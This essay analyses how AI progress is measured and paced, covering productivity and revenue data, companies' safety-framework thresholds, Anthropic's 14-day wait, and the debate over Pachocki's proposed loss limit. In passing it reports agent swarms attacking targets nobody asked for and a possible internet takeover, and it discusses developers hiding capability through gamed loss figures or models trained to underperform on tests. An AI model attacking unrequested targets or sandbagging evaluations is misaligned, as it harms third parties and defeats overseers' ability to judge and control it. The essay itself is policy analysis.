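US figures for the third quarter of 2026 show how wide the gap can be. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier, a rise at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). If these rates continued, output would double in about 16 years and output per hour in about 33. Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast as before.

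Part of the 4.3% reflects investment in data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI they run is useful. Productivity is a better test of usefulness, and it has not accelerated. This doesn't contradict METR, because AI research employs so few workers that even a tenfold gain there would barely register in national productivity. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that improving any small sector can't transform the economy, whereas replacing human labour in general could, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Judging by the productivity figures, that replacement hasn't begun on a large scale.

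### Revenue as an earlier signal

AI companies' revenue should move before national output does, because customers pay for a tool before it changes an industry. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

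The mix of companies can explain much of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its old growth rate after catching up with OpenAI.

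Revenue can also be tied to capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At that rate, Anthropic's recent gain of about 29 points a year on its internal index would imply 86-fold annual growth. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is an annualised rate of 81-fold. The match is probably a coincidence, because a single quarter is very little data and Anthropic's index isn't on the same scale as the public one.

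Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. A company can raise it by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by changing its prices. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project update said that competition between similar models could lower revenue while capability rose, and that suppliers could raise it by financing their own customers.

The price of computing may also be a useful signal. It had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. The H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten copies of a GPT-5-level model. If one such copy could replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, customers would bid the rent up much further. A sustained rise would suggest that demand for AI work was growing faster than companies could build data centres.

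The same shortage limits revenue. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing 81-fold a year, because there weren't enough chips to serve the customers and the company could raise prices only so far. Once a company has sold all its computing power, its revenue can grow quickly only if prices rise or its models need less computing for the same work. Otherwise the company has to wait for new chips, buildings and grid connections.

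## Can safety limits be set in units of progress instead of dates?

A company that tests its models every six months covers half a year of progress with each test. If the pace of progress doubles, each test has to cover what used to take a year, and at five times the original pace, what used to take two and a half years. A rule written in units of progress would make tests more frequent as development speeds up.

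AI companies have put such rules in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these frameworks as guidelines in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. In late 2026, company leaders went further and proposed limits on progress itself.

### When to test a model

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute.

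If effective compute grows g-fold a year, an n-fold rise takes ln n ÷ ln g years. The table compares two estimates of past growth. One is 10.8-fold a year, which assumes that efficiency triples annually, and the other is Anthropic's rough estimate of 35-fold a year for 2018 to 2024.

| Trigger | At 10.8-fold a year | At 35-fold a year | At twice the 35-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
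| 4× | 7 months | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 6× | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Whether the fourfold trigger is stricter than a six-month timetable therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check. A company that underestimates its own algorithmic progress will test too rarely. At the pace in the last column, a fourfold rise takes only ten weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven, so the next review would fall due before the first had finished unless the tests got faster or development waited for them.

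None of the companies trusted effective compute to capture improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added a calendar rule calling for new tests after every three months of such improvements. Anthropic lengthened its interval to six months in October 2024. It said it used calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely.

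### Thresholds for the pace of research

Companies have also tried to define the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that they need stronger safeguards. They chose different quantities and different reference periods:

| Framework | What the company measures | Reference period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Pace of algorithmic progress | Not stated | For example, 3× |
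| Anthropic, October 2024 | Growth in effective compute of the world's most capable model | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 | Two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Time needed for a "generational" improvement | 2024 | One-fifth of the time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress in AI | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall progress in capabilities | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2× |

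Anthropic's October 2024 threshold was two years of progress in a single year. At 35-fold a year, two years of progress is about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold. But if the true past rate was 10.8-fold a year, two years of progress is only 117-fold, and the 1,000-fold figure would set the threshold at nearly three times the old pace instead of twice, as the definition implies.

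Google DeepMind's early example is closer to Anthropic's rule than it looks. By Cotra's arithmetic, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress doubles the total pace if compute and algorithms had been contributing equally. Google DeepMind's later wording is harder to apply because it doesn't specify which period "historical rates" covers or how much counts as "substantially".

OpenAI's threshold for its "Critical" level is much higher. Its example was a generational improvement, such as the step from the reasoning model o1 to o3, made in only four weeks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A gain of 6.5 points every four weeks would be about 85 points a year, nearly three times Anthropic's recent pace of 29. A superhuman research agent would also trigger the "Critical" level. OpenAI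 defined the lower "High" level by labour uplift instead. A model reaches it when its impact equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

The companies make all these judgements themselves. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer made them. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Google DeepMind assigns them to internal safety councils.

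### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's July 2026 threshold is the first of these that a company may have reached. Cotra summarises it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be progressing at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

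In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its own review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 were past what it calls the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's capability score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025, so the threshold for the first condition is double that, or 30 points a year. The measured rate since then is about 29. METR's interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell from these scores whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Most of METR's team did conclude, from all the evidence they saw, that the pace had roughly doubled.

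The reference period matters much more than that one point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, when AI was contributing little to research. Anyone who compared today's pace with the years before that date would find a much larger increase and credit AI assistance with a change it didn't cause. The words "fastest sustained rate" guard against this. METR's reference period begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely after the earlier acceleration and fits Anthropic's rule reasonably well. But if the comparison has to cover every developer, METR's ratio drops to 1.4, well short of the threshold.

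The second condition could mean either that AI must be the main reason for the acceleration or that AI must double the pace by itself. METR's guess of 80% is enough for the first reading but not the second, because 80% of the increase gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. The phrase "plausibly attributable", as Cotra gives it, fits the first reading better.

The condition also uses the word "expect", so a company that believes it will soon be moving twice as fast has arguably met it. But Anthropic's sentence isn't quite a forecast, because companies routinely use "may" in securities filings to warn of things that might never happen. Cotra's reading still seems more natural, but it relies on METR's judgement of evidence that she couldn't see.

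A better rule would specify what happens when the measurement is uncertain. METR's interval includes values above and below twofold, so Anthropic would now count as over the threshold if it had to show that its pace was below twofold, but under it if a critic had to show that the pace was above twofold.

No outsider has the authority to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among the changes since the previous report. The change seems to be an improvement, because the new definition covers acceleration that comes before full automation, which METR had criticised Anthropic in February for overlooking. But a company approaching a threshold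 could just as easily loosen it.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

A threshold can indicate that research has sped up without requiring a company to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

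He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety research.

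Anthropic's first concrete limits were in days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

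Unlike a fixed review date, a fixed wait between models slows development most when development is fastest, even though it contains no measure of progress. Suppose a company needs 120 days to get from one model to the next, and each new model has to wait 14 days before it can help with its successor. The wait makes the cycle 12% longer. If AI assistance cuts the 120 days to 30, the same wait makes the cycle 47% longer. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most about six cycles a year, however fast its research became.

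In practice the effect would be weaker, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and a company could make each new model a bigger improvement over the last. The wait also ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned to control the new model.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company first wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains a little over three points on its index in six weeks, which would have taken nearly three months at the old pace. It will lose less than that if its researchers keep improving their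 methods during the delay.

### Pachocki's limit on loss

In the November post that published OpenAI's loss curve, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Each limit would be defined by progress in capability and lifted after enough progress in safety, without reference to dates.

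Such a limit gives less warning as progress accelerates. If companies set it 0.05 below the best current loss, they would take more than two years to reach it at the 2022–2025 rate that Cotra and Denain estimated, but only about four months at the rate since February 2026. But they would then have to stop until the safety research succeeded.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Pachocki himself had listed several problems: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues worry much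 less about the missing link to dangers and the unknown lower limit on loss. Those two problems make it hard to decide when to slow down, and they think it is already time to do so.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

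The most important is that loss misses reinforcement learning. Suppose companies had agreed to train nothing with a loss below 0.89, an invented figure. Applied to past OpenAI models, with the losses and scores that Faisal reports, the limit would have worked like this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Yes |
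| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | No |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that loss gives only a lower bound.

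Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat easily. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong.

A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes a related concern in Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to look for better training methods.

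Larsen and colleagues accept that the gap is serious. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add more limits rather than reject this one. The disagreement is about what companies would do in the meantime. If they would expand reinforcement learning anyway, a loss limit still removes one source of progress. But if the limit caused them to shift most of their effort to reinforcement learning, they could end up with models that are nearly as capable and harder to trust. The evidence on flawed environments gives some support to Kaplan's worry, though companies can fix their environments.

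### Cheating and comparing

Larsen and colleagues show how easily perplexity can mislead, using the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability.

A less obvious trick would be to add one meaningless fragment to the model's vocabulary and always give it a 5% probability. Every real fragment would then get 95% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. At the recent rate of improvement, that would hide four months of progress, and the company could undo it by ignoring the extra fragment. A competent auditor with access to the code would catch this. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors could train a suspect model further to check for hidden abilities. They think honest changes are harder to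 handle, such as when a company switches to predicting several fragments at once and its loss is no longer directly comparable.

Comparing companies by their models' loss requires at least a common text and a common unit. Loss per character can serve as the unit. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 per fragment and its fragments average four characters, while another has a loss of 1.00 and its fragments average five. Per character, the losses are 0.225 and 0.20, so the second model predicts better although its reported loss is higher. A common text is harder to choose, because a company that trains mostly on code would reach the limit sooner on a test made mostly of code. The test would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

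Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a test fairly easily. Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that are comparable only among one company's models, because they would still show a change in the pace of progress. Such scores would be enough for monitoring but not for a common limit. If each company had to stay within a fixed distance of its own current loss, the rule would lock in the leader's advantage, and trailing companies would have little reason to sign.

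### Progress that accumulates during a pause

A limit on finished models doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an overhang. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a one-year limit, a company could catch up on the year's algorithmic progress in its first training run after the limit ended. Someone could also steal or leak the methods in the meantime, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to pull ahead very quickly.

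Other ways of slowing down have the same problem. If companies move chips from capabilities research to safety, they can move them back. If they wait before using a new model, its abilities build up unused. Larsen and colleagues argue that a temporary limit does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that companies could lift limits gradually. Larsen and colleagues would favour Pachocki's limit much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic progress in pretraining. This broader limit would address the overhang but be harder to enforce, because outsiders can detect a huge training run more easily than a good idea tested on a few chips.

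### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also score the finished model, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index. He would test whether the model can evade monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 凤凰网科技, he thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period.

A score for the finished model does capture reinforcement learning, but the company can measure it only after building the model. Kaplan himself notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so loss gives an earlier point at which to stop. A developer could also cheat on capability scores by training a model to do badly on the tests. It would have more reason to do this with a model for its own research, which is the more worrying kind here, than with a product it wants to sell.

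A measure of research speed would come later still. At 15 points a year, a company gains just under 4 points in three months, and at 29 it gains about 7. The difference is roughly the size of the error in one strong model's score, so evaluators might need six months or more to be confident that the pace had doubled. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. The test for evading monitoring is the most promising addition, because it measures the safety problem directly, without inferring danger from capability.

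### Who checks the numbers

OpenAI accepted that its loss curve would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. A limit that relies on such data therefore needs someone who can see the data without publishing it. Amodei and Kaplan propose evaluators who work inside the companies.

In September, Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this would fail without government enforcement. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the state requires those supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf expected AI evaluators either to depend on the industry for their salaries or to earn so much less than their neighbours that they would eventually apply for jobs in the industry. He compared the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship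 with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

METR's unpaid work at Anthropic partly answers Karpf's objection, since METR's conclusion was less favorable to the company than Anthropic's own. But one METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic, which also controlled what METR could publish. Karpf's central point is about power, and a critical report doesn't refute it while the company can still end the evaluators' access. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this by including embedded evaluators in proposed legislation.

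A legal limit would need a unit that stays useful as AI methods improve. California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Better methods had kept them below the threshold, although 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development. A limit in effective compute would adjust for better methods, but a regulator would then have to estimate every company's algorithmic efficiency, which the companies regard as one of their most valuable secrets.
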